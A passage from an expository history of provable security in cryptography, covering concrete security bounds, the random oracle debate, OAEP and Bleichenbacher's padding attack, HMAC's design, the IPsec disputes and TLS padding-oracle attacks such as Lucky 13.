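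If the deployer will accept an added risk of 2⁻²⁰, DES allows about 23,000 messages. This comes from setting 2 × 2¹⁴ × q² / 2⁶⁴ equal to 2⁻²⁰, where *q* is the number of messages, which gives q² = 2²⁹. With the 1994 constant, *q* is about 19,000.

| For messages of one kilobyte | DES | AES |
|---|---|---|
| Block length | 64 bits | 128 bits |
| Added chance of forgery after a billion messages | no guarantee | at most 2⁻⁵⁵ |
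| Messages before the added chance can reach 2⁻²⁰ | about 23,000 | about 200 trillion |

A system that sends ten such messages a second would use up the DES allowance in less than 40 minutes. The operator could then change the key, but each new key adds another one-in-a-million risk. A cipher with a longer key but the same block length would not raise the limit, because the second term depends only on block length. An engineer in 1990 had no principled way to reach either conclusion.

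The loss of the guarantee does not mean that an attack exists. Preneel and van Oorschot found an attack that needs about 2^(*n*/2) messages, or roughly four billion for DES. For kilobyte messages, the guarantee disappears completely at about 24 million messages. Between those figures, neither this theorem nor this attack settles whether the scheme is safe. Bellare says the proof and the attack roughly meet, which is fair for short messages. He wanted researchers to look for both proofs and attacks, since an attack shows how much a proof could still improve.

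The theorem also covers only messages of a single length, and its authors had trouble with that restriction. To make their 1993 protocols practical, Bellare and Rogaway recommended a form of the CBC-MAC that puts the message's length in a final block, citing a lemma from the CBC-MAC work as justification. The final version of the CBC-MAC paper shows that this form is open to forgery. Bellare and Rogaway had also recommended discarding half of the output, which hinders the attack, but they gave other reasons for doing so.

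Encryption got the same treatment in 1997. The full version of that work, *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000), compares the old approach to asking only whether a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time. Most of the study of algorithms begins after that question has been answered. The paper also counts the adversary's resources separately, including computation and access to genuine ciphertexts, because an adversary can buy more computers much more easily than it can persuade a bank to encrypt more messages.

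Bellare and colleagues compared four definitions of secure encryption that are equivalent by the polynomial-time standard and found that some are stronger in concrete terms. A scheme that does well in the left-or-right game does about equally well under the other three definitions, but the reverse does not always hold, and they showed that no better proof could close the gap. They also found that counter mode, which encrypts a running counter and XORs the result with the message, has a better security bound than the popular CBC mode. That comparison assumes that counter mode uses a random function. With a real block cipher, which never maps two different inputs to the same output, the difference between the bounds is smaller.

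Explicit numbers were not entirely new either. Bellare and colleagues note that some early papers on public-key encryption had carefully stated the efficiency of their reductions, and that many later authors stopped doing so, although they had no mathematical reason to stop.

### Pretending that a hash function is random

The closed box makes sense for block ciphers because they have secret keys. Many practical schemes also use a hash function, such as SHA-1, which turns an input of any length into a short string. A hash function has no key, so anyone can run it. An adversary can always tell it from a random function by computing the outputs itself.

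In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway proposed analysing schemes as if the hash function were a random function. In their random oracle model, everyone, including the adversary, can query a public oracle that returns a random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. The designer proves the scheme secure in this idealised setting and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function. The proofs are easier because the adversary can learn about the oracle's outputs only by querying it. A reduction can record the adversary's queries and even choose the answers, provided that they look random.

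The reason for doing this was efficiency. Dolev, Dwork and Naor already had a public-key encryption scheme that resisted chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the adversary learns how ciphertexts of its own choice decrypt, and their proof needed no random oracle. But the scheme was many orders of magnitude slower than anything practical. With a random oracle, Bellare and Rogaway could design schemes, such as OAEP, that were as efficient as the unproven ones already in use. Bellare calls the model a "bridge" between theory and practice. He accepts that it gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary proof, but thinks it is better than none. In practice, people who attack such schemes usually treat the hash function as random, and a proof in the model rules out every attack that does so.

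In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, first presented in 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

In a simplified example, a secure signature scheme is given a strange extra rule. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a computer program and compares the program's outputs with those of the hash function, on more inputs than the program has bits. If they all agree, the signer reveals the secret key. A truly random function has no short description, so a program could pass only by chance, and the rule doesn't weaken the scheme. But a real hash function is a short public program, so an adversary can submit its code as the message and receive the key.

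Bellare replied in 1999 that such examples were "somewhat contrived" and that the problem did not arise with any real construction. He and Rogaway had proposed a rule of thumb: keep the scheme and the hash function "independent", so that the scheme doesn't somehow refer to the hash function. He admitted that the rule was fuzzy.

The two sides mostly agree about what such a proof rules out. A summary of the result by Canetti and colleagues presents it as refuting the belief that a proof with a random oracle excludes "generic attacks". Bellare uses the same phrase for attacks that treat the hash function as random, and the proof does exclude those. The attack in the example is generic in that it works for every hash function, but it uses the function's code, so Bellare's claim never covered it. The two sides still disagree about whether real adversaries will find attacks like this one on schemes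 that nobody designed to fail.

Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that calling a counterexample contrived does not protect a concept from it. He says that contrived examples are often the clearest way to expose a mistake in a concept, and that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another. People once dismissed unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks as contrived, he notes, and such attacks later harmed real systems. He compares the random oracle model to the biblical bronze serpent, which Moses made to cure snake bites and King Hezekiah destroyed centuries later because people had begun to worship it. Goldreich would prefer to abolish the model, but failing that, he would keep it as a sanity check with a strong warning.

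His objection is partly about how people behave. If engineers read "secure in the random oracle model" as "secure", they mistake a careful compromise for a full guarantee. But without the model, engineers in the 1990s would not have adopted the scheme of Dolev, Dwork and Naor, which was too inefficient for them to run. They would probably have kept using schemes with no proof at all, so Bellare's comparison with those schemes seems right for that period.

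### Are definitions found or made?

The programme had enabled theorists to analyse DES, the CBC-MAC and Kerberos without any great mathematical discovery. Rogaway asks why they had not done this earlier, and answers that cryptography is "socially constructed". He thinks the tastes and habits of cryptographers shape their definitions much more than those of physicists shape their discoveries. On the usual view, physicists found quarks because quarks exist, and physicists on another planet would find them too.

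As evidence, he contrasts American cryptography, which grew out of theoretical computer science and favours proofs, with European cryptography, which owes more to coding theory and electrical engineering and has put more effort into breaking ciphers. He also points out that a separate community studies Tor, a system for anonymous communication, and he sees no good intellectual reason for the separation. Another example comes from his own work. When he and his co-authors defined shared-key encryption in 1997, they took for granted that the sender would use random bits. Implementers often fail to produce good random bits, and a later definition requires only a value that never repeats, such as a counter.

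Heavy use of a technique did not guarantee that anyone would define the problem it solved, whether the users were banks or theorists. Rogaway gives another example in his 2014 summary: garbled circuits, a technique from the 1980s that lets someone run a computation without understanding the data in it. More than 3,000 papers cite the original work, but for about thirty years nobody gave a general definition of the problem that garbled circuits solve. Rogaway thinks researchers never asked for one because they had always seen garbled circuits as a technique.

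Rogaway names Goldreich as his opponent. Goldreich wrote his essay to answer Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who had criticised provable security, and he insists that cryptographic research is part of science. On his account, a cryptographer starts from a natural security concern, describes an ideal system that satisfies it, and requires the real system to behave like the ideal one. For encryption, the ideal is a private channel that the adversary can't reach. If the concern is natural and the ideal is clear, little in the definition depends on personal taste.

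But Goldreich concedes more than Rogaway's contrast suggests. When he says that cryptographers' research belongs to science, he presents this as an empirical fact about how most of them see themselves. He says the basic models of a discipline rest on intuition. He even calls polynomial time a convenient convention that theorists have sometimes mistaken for the theory itself, and he thinks explicit resource bounds deserve more attention, which is close to the case for concrete security.

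The history partly supports each of them. Once researchers had agreed on a problem, they tended to converge on similar ideas, which looks more like discovery than fashion. Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions of secure encryption were equivalent to one that Yao had suggested. Diffie, van Oorschot and Wiener described the idea behind matching conversations before Bellare and Rogaway made it formal, and Bird's group told Bellare and Rogaway that it had also been planning to work on general definitions.

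Theorists had more choice in defining the problem. In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway treated authentication as a goal in itself and added session keys to it. By 1995 they had changed their minds about what users needed, although no theorem had changed. They thought that authentication alone was rarely useful, since by the time Alice learns that she has been talking to Bob, he may have gone. They considered key distribution the right goal for most applications.

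If Goldreich is right, customers can draw attention to a concern, but their preferences don't determine whether a definition addresses it adequately. He also defends researchers' freedom to study what they choose instead of what other people think is "begging for study", so customers can't require them to produce a definition. Rogaway's view gives demand a larger role. If users' abilities and habits help determine which definition is useful, then people who deploy cryptography know things that theorists need. But his view also explains how a research community can ignore those people for decades when their problems don't look like the kind it respects.

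Credit-card encryption is an example, consistent with both views, of industry giving theorists a problem to work on. Companies wanted to encrypt the card numbers in a database without changing their format, so each encrypted number also had to be a string of 16 digits. Standard block ciphers don't produce such strings, because they work on binary blocks of fixed length. Rogaway and a student identified the general problem in 2002. Theorists already had most of the answer, since the definition they needed was the familiar one for a block cipher, applied to strings of digits.

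Theorists took longer to define security for the three-party problem that Kerberos addresses. Bellare and Rogaway published a definition in 1995, 17 years after Needham and Schroeder posed the problem. By then, Bellare and Rogaway had both gone to work among people who needed one.

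## Which analysed schemes did Internet commerce adopt, and why?

In 1994 a shop on the web had no standard way to take a card payment. A customer could type a card number into a page, but the number then passed through machines owned by people neither side knew. Banks had distributed their keys by courier, but a web shop couldn't do this because it didn't know in advance who its customers would be. Web sellers needed public-key encryption, which lets strangers set up a shared secret, in software that customers already had.

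### Two ways to send a card number

Netscape, which made the most popular browser of the time, designed SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) for this purpose. The shop's server sends a certificate, in which a company that the browser trusts vouches for the server's public key. The browser generates a random secret, encrypts it with that key and sends it to the server. Both sides then derive keys from the secret and use them to encrypt and authenticate the rest of the visit. The customer needs no key and may not notice the exchange.

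Netscape never released the first version of SSL, and the second, released in 1995, had serious flaws. SSL 2.0 didn't authenticate the opening negotiation, so an attacker could remove all but the weakest cipher from the browser's list. That September, two Berkeley students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, found that Netscape's browser derived its secrets from the time of day and two process numbers, which an attacker could guess. No security definition would have prevented this, because the fault was in the software, not the scheme. Netscape redesigned the protocol and published SSL 3.0 in 1996.

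Even a perfect SSL would protect the card number only on its way to the shop, which could then leak or misuse it. In 1995 IBM researchers including Bellare proposed a family of protocols called *i*KP to address this. The customer encrypts the card details so that only the bank's payment gateway can read them. The shop forwards the ciphertext with its own record of the order, and the gateway checks that the two agree. The *i* is the number of parties that have their own public keys. In 1KP only the gateway has one, in 2KP shops do too, and in 3KP customers also have keys and can sign their orders. The designers listed what each party needed from a payment, such as the customer's assurance that nobody could charge her card without her authorisation.

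Visa and Mastercard first backed rival protocols, then agreed in 1996 on a single one, SET (Secure Electronic Transaction), which drew on iKP.

### Padding a card number

SET's designers had to encrypt card numbers with RSA, but applying RSA directly to a card number is insecure. RSA turns a number *m* into *m*^*e* mod *n*, where *e* and *n* are public. A card number has 16 digits, but the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit computed from the others, so an eavesdropper who knows the issuer has only a billion candidates. She can encrypt each one and see which result matches the ciphertext.

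The usual remedy is to pad the message with random data first. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold RSA, had published a padding format in a standard called PKCS #1. In version 1.5, as Dowad sets out, the block to be encrypted is a zero byte, a byte with the value 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another zero byte, and then the data. The random bytes stop the guessing attack, but nobody had proved anything about the format's security.

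In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published an alternative, OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding). The sender picks a random string *r* and uses two hash functions, G and H. With ∥ for joining strings and ⊕ for XOR, the sender computes:

s = (m ∥ 00…0) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

ciphertext = (s ∥ t)^*e* mod *n*

G(r) masks the message, and H(s) masks *r*. Removing the first mask requires *r*, and recovering *r* requires all of *s*, so an adversary who works out only part of the block should learn nothing about the message. The receiver undoes RSA with the private key, computes r = t ⊕ H(s) and then s ⊕ G(r), and rejects the ciphertext unless the zeros are in place. With 128 zero bits, a ciphertext made up blindly passes this check with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸.

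The zeros were meant to provide security against chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the adversary plays the left-or-right game but can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it is trying to crack. Bellare and Rogaway reasoned that this extra power is useless against OAEP, because the adversary must compute G(r) and H(s) to make a ciphertext that passes the check, and then it already knows the message inside. They called this property plaintext awareness and gave a proof in the random oracle model.

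OAEP added little computation, since two hashes and two XORs take almost no time compared with the RSA operation. A later scheme by Cramer and Shoup needed no random oracle, but Bellare estimates that its decryption took about five times as long. SET used OAEP to encrypt card numbers, and because SET was a new protocol, this choice didn't inconvenience any existing users.

SET failed. Shops and banks had to install new systems, and customers had to obtain certificates and "wallet" software before they could buy anything, whereas SSL was already in the browser. US law limited a cardholder's liability for fraud to $50, so customers had little reason to adopt a protocol that mainly protected them from shops. SET was better analysed than SSL but failed for reasons unrelated to its analysis, and OAEP lost what could have been its largest group of users.

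### A million questions for a server

SSL kept the older padding. Bleichenbacher (1998), a researcher at Bell Laboratories, showed how to attack it in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard*. The attack assumes that someone can send ciphertexts to a server and learn only whether each one decrypts to a correctly padded block, which an SSL 3.0 server could reveal through its error messages. With enough queries, that one bit per ciphertext is sufficient to recover an encrypted message.

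The attacker first records somebody's visit to a shop, including the ciphertext *c* of the padded block *m* in which the browser sent its secret. In RSA, multiplying *c* by *s*^*e* gives a ciphertext of *m* × *s* mod *n*. The attacker doesn't know *m* but can choose *s*, so she can have the server decrypt any multiple of *m* and report whether the result looks valid.

A small example shows why that helps. Suppose *n* is 9,991, and a number counts as correctly padded if it lies between 200 and 299. The recorded block was valid, so the attacker knows that *m* is one of those hundred numbers. (It is 250.)

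1. She tries multipliers in turn. Those from 2 to 33 are useless, because *m* × *s* is too big to be valid and too small to wrap around past 9,991. She starts at 34, and the server rejects every attempt until she reaches 41.
2. The server accepts 41, so 41 × *m* must be between 200 and 299 more than a multiple of 9,991. Since *m* is between 200 and 299, 41 × *m* is between 8,200 and 12,259, and the only multiple that fits is 9,991 itself. So 41 × *m* lies between 10,191 and 10,290, which means that *m* is 249 or 250.
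3. She tries 81. If *m* were 249, the result would be 187, which is invalid. The server accepts, because 250 gives 268. She now knows *m*.

With a real key the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and valid blocks are much rarer. For a 1,024-bit key, the chance that a random block begins with the right two bytes is between one in 65,536 and one in 32,768, so the early successes take most of the queries. After that the attacker can choose multipliers that roughly halve the remaining range each time. She needs about a thousand halvings, but each takes only a few queries. The total is about a million queries, and the attack became known as the "million message attack". *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, a paper from 2000, gives a lower figure of a few hundred thousand. The attacker ends up with the browser's secret and can read the whole recorded visit, including the card number, but she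 still doesn't have the server's private key.

Goldreich noted that people had once dismissed chosen-ciphertext attacks as contrived. Here a busy web server automatically gave the adversary one bit, much less help than the full decryption the definition allows.

In a June 1998 statement, reposted to a mailing list as *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), RSA called SSL servers potentially vulnerable. It listed SET and the secure email format S/MIME among the protocols that resisted the attack or already had protection against it.

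RSA Laboratories then adopted OAEP in version 2.0 of PKCS #1. Bellare says it was chosen because it had a proof against chosen-ciphertext attacks and was just as practical as the old padding. He adds that he and Rogaway had not thought of Bleichenbacher's attack when they designed it. This is the best argument for definitions in this episode, because a definition that covers every way of using a decryption service also covers attacks that nobody has published. Still, OAEP had been available for four years, with the same proof and just as practical, and PKCS #1 changed only after the attack.

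### Keeping the old padding

Version 2.0 did not remove the old padding, and RSA issued patches for people who wanted to keep using it. The first version of TLS, the standardised successor to SSL, kept the old format in 1999, with instructions for servers to hide whether the padding was correct. If the padding is wrong, the server is supposed to make up a random secret and continue. The connection fails a little later, as it would if the padding had been right but the attacker had not known the secret.

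The patch was easier to deploy than OAEP because a shop could install it on its own server and be safe the same day, whereas OAEP would have helped only if the customer's browser supported it too. For the same reason, the old padding stayed in use after the emergency. AQtive Guard's *Chosen ciphertext attacks* lists it as a way of setting up keys in every version of TLS up to 1.2, and the designers of version 1.2 said they kept it for compatibility with earlier versions.

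But hiding one bit is difficult. A server can reveal it through a different error code, a dropped connection or a slightly slower reply, and each new piece of software can repeat the mistake. In December 2017 Hanno Böck and colleagues reported in "Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat" (ROBOT) that well-known sites were still vulnerable, nineteen years later. Paragon Initiative Enterprises reports that the researchers signed a message of their own with Facebook's private key. They didn't need to have the key, because RSA signing and RSA decryption are the same mathematical operation, and Bleichenbacher's method lets an attacker get the server to perform it on any number.

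OAEP does not remove this difficulty entirely. An attack published in 2001 works against software that reports a decrypted number too large to be a proper block differently from a failed check of the zeros. It needs far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher's. The definition assumes that the adversary sees either a message or a single kind of refusal, so it does not cover software that returns two kinds.

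### The hole in the proof

OAEP had been recommended because of a security proof that turned out to be incomplete. Bellare and Rogaway had claimed that OAEP was secure with any one-way permutation (a function that shuffles its inputs and is hard to reverse), such as RSA. In 2001 Victor Shoup, who had designed the rival scheme with Cramer, showed that their proof did not support this claim.

The trouble lies in when the adversary asks for decryptions. The original notion of plaintext awareness deals with an adversary that makes up ciphertexts from nothing. In the full game the adversary also holds the ciphertext it is trying to crack, and it might alter that one instead. Shoup imagined a one-way permutation with two odd features. It leaves *s* in plain view, and it lets anyone who has the encrypted form of *t* compute the encrypted form of *t* ⊕ δ for any δ. The adversary picks a change Δ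 and does the following:

new s = s ⊕ (Δ ∥ 00…0)

new t = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(new s)

The receiver computes *r* as (new t) ⊕ H(new s), which equals t ⊕ H(s), so *r* is unchanged. Removing the mask G(r) then gives *m* ⊕ Δ followed by the zeros, and the check passes. The adversary asks for the decryption and XORs it with Δ to recover *m*. It never computed G(r), so the claim that whoever makes a valid ciphertext must already know its contents is false in this case.

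RSA has neither of these features, and nobody broke OAEP with RSA. Within the year Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern repaired the proof. The attack depends on knowing *s*, and they showed that anyone who could extract *s* from an RSA ciphertext could reverse RSA completely. OAEP with RSA is therefore secure under the assumption people had made from the beginning. But the new reduction is looser than the old one was thought to be. An adversary that breaks the scheme with probability ε yields an attack on RSA that succeeds with probability closer to ε², so an engineer who relies on this bound needs longer keys for the same guarantee.

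For seven years, people preferred OAEP partly because of a proof that did not establish what they thought it did. When Bellare compared schemes in 1999, he listed OAEP as proven secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. The designers of SET and PKCS #1 were lucky that the scheme was sound where they used it, but they also benefited from a precise claim, which allowed Shoup to find the error. The old padding had no security argument that anyone could check in this way.

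### Making a MAC from a hash function

SSL and other protocols also needed a message authentication code. By the mid-1990s many engineers wanted to build it from a hash function such as MD5, which was faster in software than DES and raised fewer problems with export law. A hash function has no key, so they had to put one in somewhere. The simplest idea is to hash the key followed by the message:

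tag = MD5(K ∥ M)

This fails because an eavesdropper can extend a message and compute the new tag without knowing the key. MD5 cuts its input into 64-byte blocks and keeps a 128-bit state, which starts at a fixed public value. A "compression function" mixes each block into the state in turn, and the final state is the output. The tag is therefore MD5's state after processing K and M. An eavesdropper who sees M and its tag can start MD5 from that state, feed in an extra block X, and obtain the correct tag for M followed by X (with some standard filler in between, which she can work out from the length). By the definition of forgery, her advantage is 1 after a single message, as it was against the CBC-MAC.

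In 1995 Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk looked for a way of adding the key that they could analyse. Their cleanest answer, NMAC, replaces MD5's public starting value with a secret one. Write F_k for the hash function started from *k*. Then

NMAC(M) = F_k₁(F_k₂(M))

The outer step hides the inner state, so an eavesdropper cannot extend it. An adversary's chance of forging a tag is provably at most the chance of forging a tag on a single block with the keyed compression function, plus the chance of finding, without knowing the inner function's key, two messages that it maps to the same value.

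Engineers had a problem with NMAC. Hash functions came as finished pieces of software, sometimes as hardware, with the starting value built in. To use NMAC, a programmer would have had to open up the MD5 code. HMAC avoids that:

HMAC(M) = H((K ⊕ opad) ∥ H((K ⊕ ipad) ∥ M))

Here H is the ordinary hash function, K is the key padded with zeros to a full block, and *ipad* and *opad* are two fixed patterns (the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5C, repeated). Because K ⊕ ipad fills exactly one block, the hash function processes it first and then continues as if it had started from a secret value that depends on the key. HMAC is thus NMAC with two keys that the hash function derives from K. This requires the further assumption that the two derived keys are as good as random ones.

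Krawczyk described this compromise as it was being made, in a message to the IPsec mailing list on 30 June 1995. He was explaining an earlier design, MD5(K, pad, text, K), which also hashed a padded key first. He wanted a design that was based on MD5 or something similar, needed no change to MD5's code, ran as fast as MD5 and had simple key requirements. He acknowledged that starting MD5 from a secret value would rest on weaker assumptions "at the cost of a minimal change in MD5 code". The group thus had a theoretically better scheme, but it offered engineers the one they could install without changing that code. Krawczyk also said that designs unrelated to MD5 might be safer or faster.

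The message also shows how to argue persuasively for a proof. Krawczyk explained pseudorandom functions by comparing them to Turing's test, with the adversary asking the questions. He answered doubts that MD5's compression function was close to random by noting that SSL and other protocols already used it to generate keys, so their designers were making the same assumption. He also described the best attack he knew, which needs the tags of about 2⁶⁴ messages under one key and would take more than half a million years at a million messages a second.

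One of his predictions had a practical test. He wrote that if somebody found collisions in MD5, meaning two inputs with the same output, the keyed version would not necessarily fall, because the attacker would not know the starting state. Researchers did find such collisions in 2004, and no practical forgery of HMAC with MD5 followed. (Bellare later gave a proof that does without collision resistance, and other cryptographers disputed what it was worth.)

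HMAC spread quickly. SSL 3.0 already used a close relative of it, taken from an early draft of the HMAC design. The Internet's standards body published HMAC in 1997, and both IPsec and TLS adopted it within two years.

### Advice that engineers did not want

IPsec was meant to protect every packet on the Internet, whatever program had sent it. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the largely volunteer body that writes Internet standards, had worked on it for years. By the summer of 1995, the companies waiting for it were impatient. On 8 June, Robert Moskowitz of Chrysler told the group's mailing list that he needed a product for a pilot in July and for production in September. Later that month, Marcus Ranum reported from a meeting of firewall makers that nobody there expected anything useful from the IETF soon.

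Rogaway joined the argument at this point. His draft, *Problems with Proposed IP Cryptography* (1995), appeared on 19 June, and he followed it ten days later with a complaint to the list. Two months earlier he had offered a replacement for the group's document on encryption with DES, he said, and had received no comments at all. He named two errors that the group had left in place:

- The document claimed that encrypting a packet in CBC mode also protected its integrity, which it does not. 
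- It allowed a counter as the initialisation vector, the value that CBC mode XORs into the first block so that equal messages encrypt differently. 

Five researchers at Cambridge, including Roger Needham, raised the same two points the next day. On the first, they pointed out that an attacker could remove blocks from either end of a packet or splice two packets together. They wrote that one could say CBC mode provides integrity poorly, but in that sense a Caesar cipher provides confidentiality. On the second, they noted that a packet may itself begin with a counter. If the two counters go up together, their XOR never changes, and the protection disappears.

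Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA and the designer of MD5, supported most of Rogaway's recommendations and concluded that the documents were not ready to become a standard. They disagreed about MACs. Rogaway had objected that using MD5 in this way was slow and had no theoretical basis, but Rivest thought better schemes were coming and did not exist yet. He suggested adopting a MAC with no key, which would be so obviously useless that nobody could leave it in place. This would put "intense pressure on the crypto community", which he expected to agree on something better within six to eighteen months. The group didn't adopt his suggestion, but HMAC's designers presented their scheme at a conference fourteen months later.

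*Some Thoughts on Community, Responsibility, and Standards* (Rogaway, 2016) reproduces a reply to Rivest from Perry Metzger, who helped write the IPsec documents. Metzger found Rogaway's comments "almost completely without merit" and regretted that he had not been vicious enough to stop people taking them seriously. During a discussion on the list of Photuris, a protocol for agreeing on keys, somebody explained that cryptographers want such a protocol to work with any primitives that meet their standard definitions, and that tying it to a particular set made analysis impossible. William Simpson, who also helped write the IPsec documents, joked that he was delighted to hear that cryptanalysis of Photuris was impossible and that it was the first perfect protocol.

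Rogaway selected and shortened these quotations twenty years later, under the heading "Once bitten, twice shy". The engineers had a better case than the quotations suggest. Their April draft already warned about a splicing attack that Steven Bellovin of AT&T had presented to the IETF in March, and told people to add separate authentication when using modes vulnerable to it. Amir Herzberg of IBM quoted Metzger as saying that the authors were "utterly and completely burned out" after their battles over the MAC, and that the documents should have been out years before. Network operators worried instead about speed. In July, *Last Call* (bmanning, 1995) argued that MD5's real fault was that it was slow, and that people who found it too slow would turn it off.

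On the technical point, however, Rogaway was right. Bellovin (1996), in *Problem Areas for the IP Security Protocols*, set out the attacks in detail. In CBC mode the receiver recovers each block of text from just two blocks of ciphertext:

Pᵢ = Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(Cᵢ)

where D is decryption with the block cipher. If somebody splices in ciphertext from another packet under the same key, only the block at the join comes out garbled. Suppose that two computers share one key for all their traffic, and that the attacker has an ordinary account on both. He records a packet that carries another user's secret, sends a packet to himself, and pastes the other user's ciphertext into it. The receiving computer decrypts the result and delivers the secret to him. He has broken the encryption without attacking DES at all. Bellovin wrote that attacks of this kind could make IPsec useless.

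Later versions of the standard cited Bellovin's paper as a warning and required products to support integrity protection. One version also required products to support encryption without it, for speed and compatibility with older equipment.

Robert Baldwin of RSA expressed some sympathy for Metzger in November 1995. In *Re: Keyed-MD5, and HTTP-NG* (Baldwin, 1995), he wished that cryptography were as advanced as bridge building. He observed that researchers had analysed the IPsec authenticator partly because the group had chosen it, and that they would analyse whatever a large organisation picked next. Deployment did bring theorists to the problem, but they tended to arrive after a scheme had been chosen.

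### What tipped each decision

| Decision | Public attack on the alternative? | Extra running cost | What adopters had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET uses OAEP | None that mattered at the time | Almost none | Nothing, as the protocol was new |
| PKCS #1 v2.0 adds OAEP | Yes, Bleichenbacher's | Almost none | Little, as the old padding stayed available |
| TLS keeps the old padding | Yes, the same one | Almost none | Browsers and servers together, against a patch for servers alone |
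| IPsec and TLS adopt HMAC | Extension forgery, against the simplest design | Small | A few lines around existing hash code |
| IPsec keeps encryption without integrity | Yes, Bellovin's | An extra pass over each packet | The protocol's structure and older equipment |

TLS offers the closest thing to a fair comparison. Its designers adopted HMAC in the first version but rejected OAEP, although both had proofs, both needed little computation, and Bellare had helped design both. Bleichenbacher's attack on the older padding gave them a further reason to choose OAEP. Timing is probably part of the explanation, since HMAC arrived while they were still writing the specification and the attack came when it was largely complete. The other part is that each server's operator could patch the older padding without waiting for anyone else.

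A public attack was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. An attack did prompt the change to PKCS #1, after a proven alternative had been available for four years. Ease of substitution comes closest to explaining all five decisions. People would probably have rejected either scheme if it had been slow to run, whatever its proof. The proof mattered later, once people had decided to change something and had several candidates that were fast enough. RSA Laboratories, for example, chose the scheme with a proof instead of inventing another padding format.

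## How did TLS come to be analysed before its release?

The proof for HMAC covers only HMAC. A protocol such as TLS combines a MAC with a cipher, a key exchange, certificates and error messages, and an attacker can look for weaknesses in how any two of them interact. Until 2014, researchers mostly analysed TLS after people had come to depend on it. For version 1.3, which appeared in 2018, they started while the designers could still change it.

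### Tag, pad, encrypt

Once a browser and a server share keys, TLS sends their data in pieces called records. For about a decade, a sender using a block cipher first computed an HMAC tag on each record's data and sequence number, so that the receiver would notice missing or reordered records. It then appended the tag and enough padding to fill the last block, and encrypted everything in CBC mode.

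IPsec instead encrypted the data first and computed the tag on the ciphertext, while SSH encrypted the message and separately computed a tag on the unencrypted message. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk, one of HMAC's designers, asked which order is safe with *any* encryption scheme that does well in the left-or-right game and *any* MAC that resists forgery. He found that only IPsec's order is. With that order, the receiver checks the tag before decrypting, so an attacker who alters a ciphertext learns only that the receiver rejected it.

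Krawczyk gave a counterexample for SSL's order. Imagine a scheme that writes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then XORs the result with a secret random string that it never uses again. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext. But an attacker can flip both bits of one pair and watch what the receiver does:

- If the message bit was 1, then 01 becomes 10 or the reverse. Both stand for 1, so the tag is still correct and the receiver accepts.
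- If the message bit was 0, then 00 becomes 11, which stands for nothing, and the receiver rejects.

The attacker has read one bit of the message, although neither the encryption nor the MAC has any flaw of its own.

Nobody used such a scheme. Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order is safe with CBC mode, and with stream ciphers that XOR the data with a random-looking string, so he considered SSL safe as people were using it. But his proof for CBC left out the padding.

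### Reading a message through its padding

Serge Vaudenay attacked TLS's padding in 2002. The last byte of a padded record gives the length of the padding before it, and every padding byte repeats that number. A correctly padded record therefore ends in 00, 01 01, 02 02 02, and so on.

Suppose a server reveals whether the padding was correct. An attacker puts one block of somebody's ciphertext, C, at the end of her own record, after a block R that she chooses. The server computes the last block of text as R ⊕ D(C), the same CBC formula that Bellovin's splicing attack used. She changes the last byte of R until the server stops reporting a padding error. The text then almost certainly ends in 00, so the last byte of D(C) equals the last byte of R.

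If that byte is 3C in hexadecimal, and the block that originally preceded C ended in 5A, the original text ended in 3C ⊕ 5A = 66, the letter "f". She can now make the text end in 01 and search for the byte before it in the same way. Each byte takes 128 attempts on average.

TLS was harder to attack than this suggests, because a server encrypted its error messages and ended the connection after a single bad record. In 2003, Vaudenay and his colleagues got around both obstacles. They could detect bad padding without reading the error message, because a server that found it skipped checking the tag and replied slightly sooner. They could also continue the attack after a connection ended, because an email program that logged in every few minutes kept sending the same password over new connections.

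Under TLS 1.1, published in 2006, servers were supposed to compute the tag even when the padding was wrong. Van der Merwe (2018) notes in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* that the working group knew this left a small difference in timing but did not think anyone could exploit it. Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in 2013 with an attack called Lucky 13.

The difference arises because HMAC's hash function works on blocks of 64 bytes. A record might decrypt to 64 bytes, 20 of which are the tag. If the padding is wrong, the server treats the record as unpadded and computes HMAC on the other 44 bytes and a 13-byte header, 57 bytes in all. If the record ends in 01 01, the server removes those two bytes, which leaves 55. The hash function adds at least nine bytes of its own, so 55 bytes fit in one block, but 57 need two. Processing the extra block takes around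 a microsecond. In its simplest form, the attack needed about eight million connections.

A proper fix took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, and later papers still found working variants of the attack. Van der Merwe concludes that replacing the whole construction earlier would have been less work. Krawczyk's general result was the better guide, because all these attacks depend on the server examining the padding before it knows that the record is genuine, which can't happen if the sender encrypts first.

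### How misuse changed the definition

Engineers had to combine encryption and authentication themselves because theorists supplied them as separate tools. Rogaway admits that if somebody had shown him an encryption scheme in the mid-1990s that also guaranteed authenticity, he might have advised them not to call it encryption. He later listed three ways in which the 1997 definition did not suit the people who used encryption:

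- They assumed that encryption also detects tampering, as the designers of Kerberos had.
- They needed to protect data that they could not encrypt. Routers must be able to read a packet's header, for example, but nobody should be able to alter it unnoticed.
- They supplied poor random bits, or a counter where CBC mode needs something unpredictable.

Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and his colleagues worked out a new definition, authenticated encryption with associated data, or AEAD. It begins with the inputs and outputs:

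C = E(K, N, A, M)

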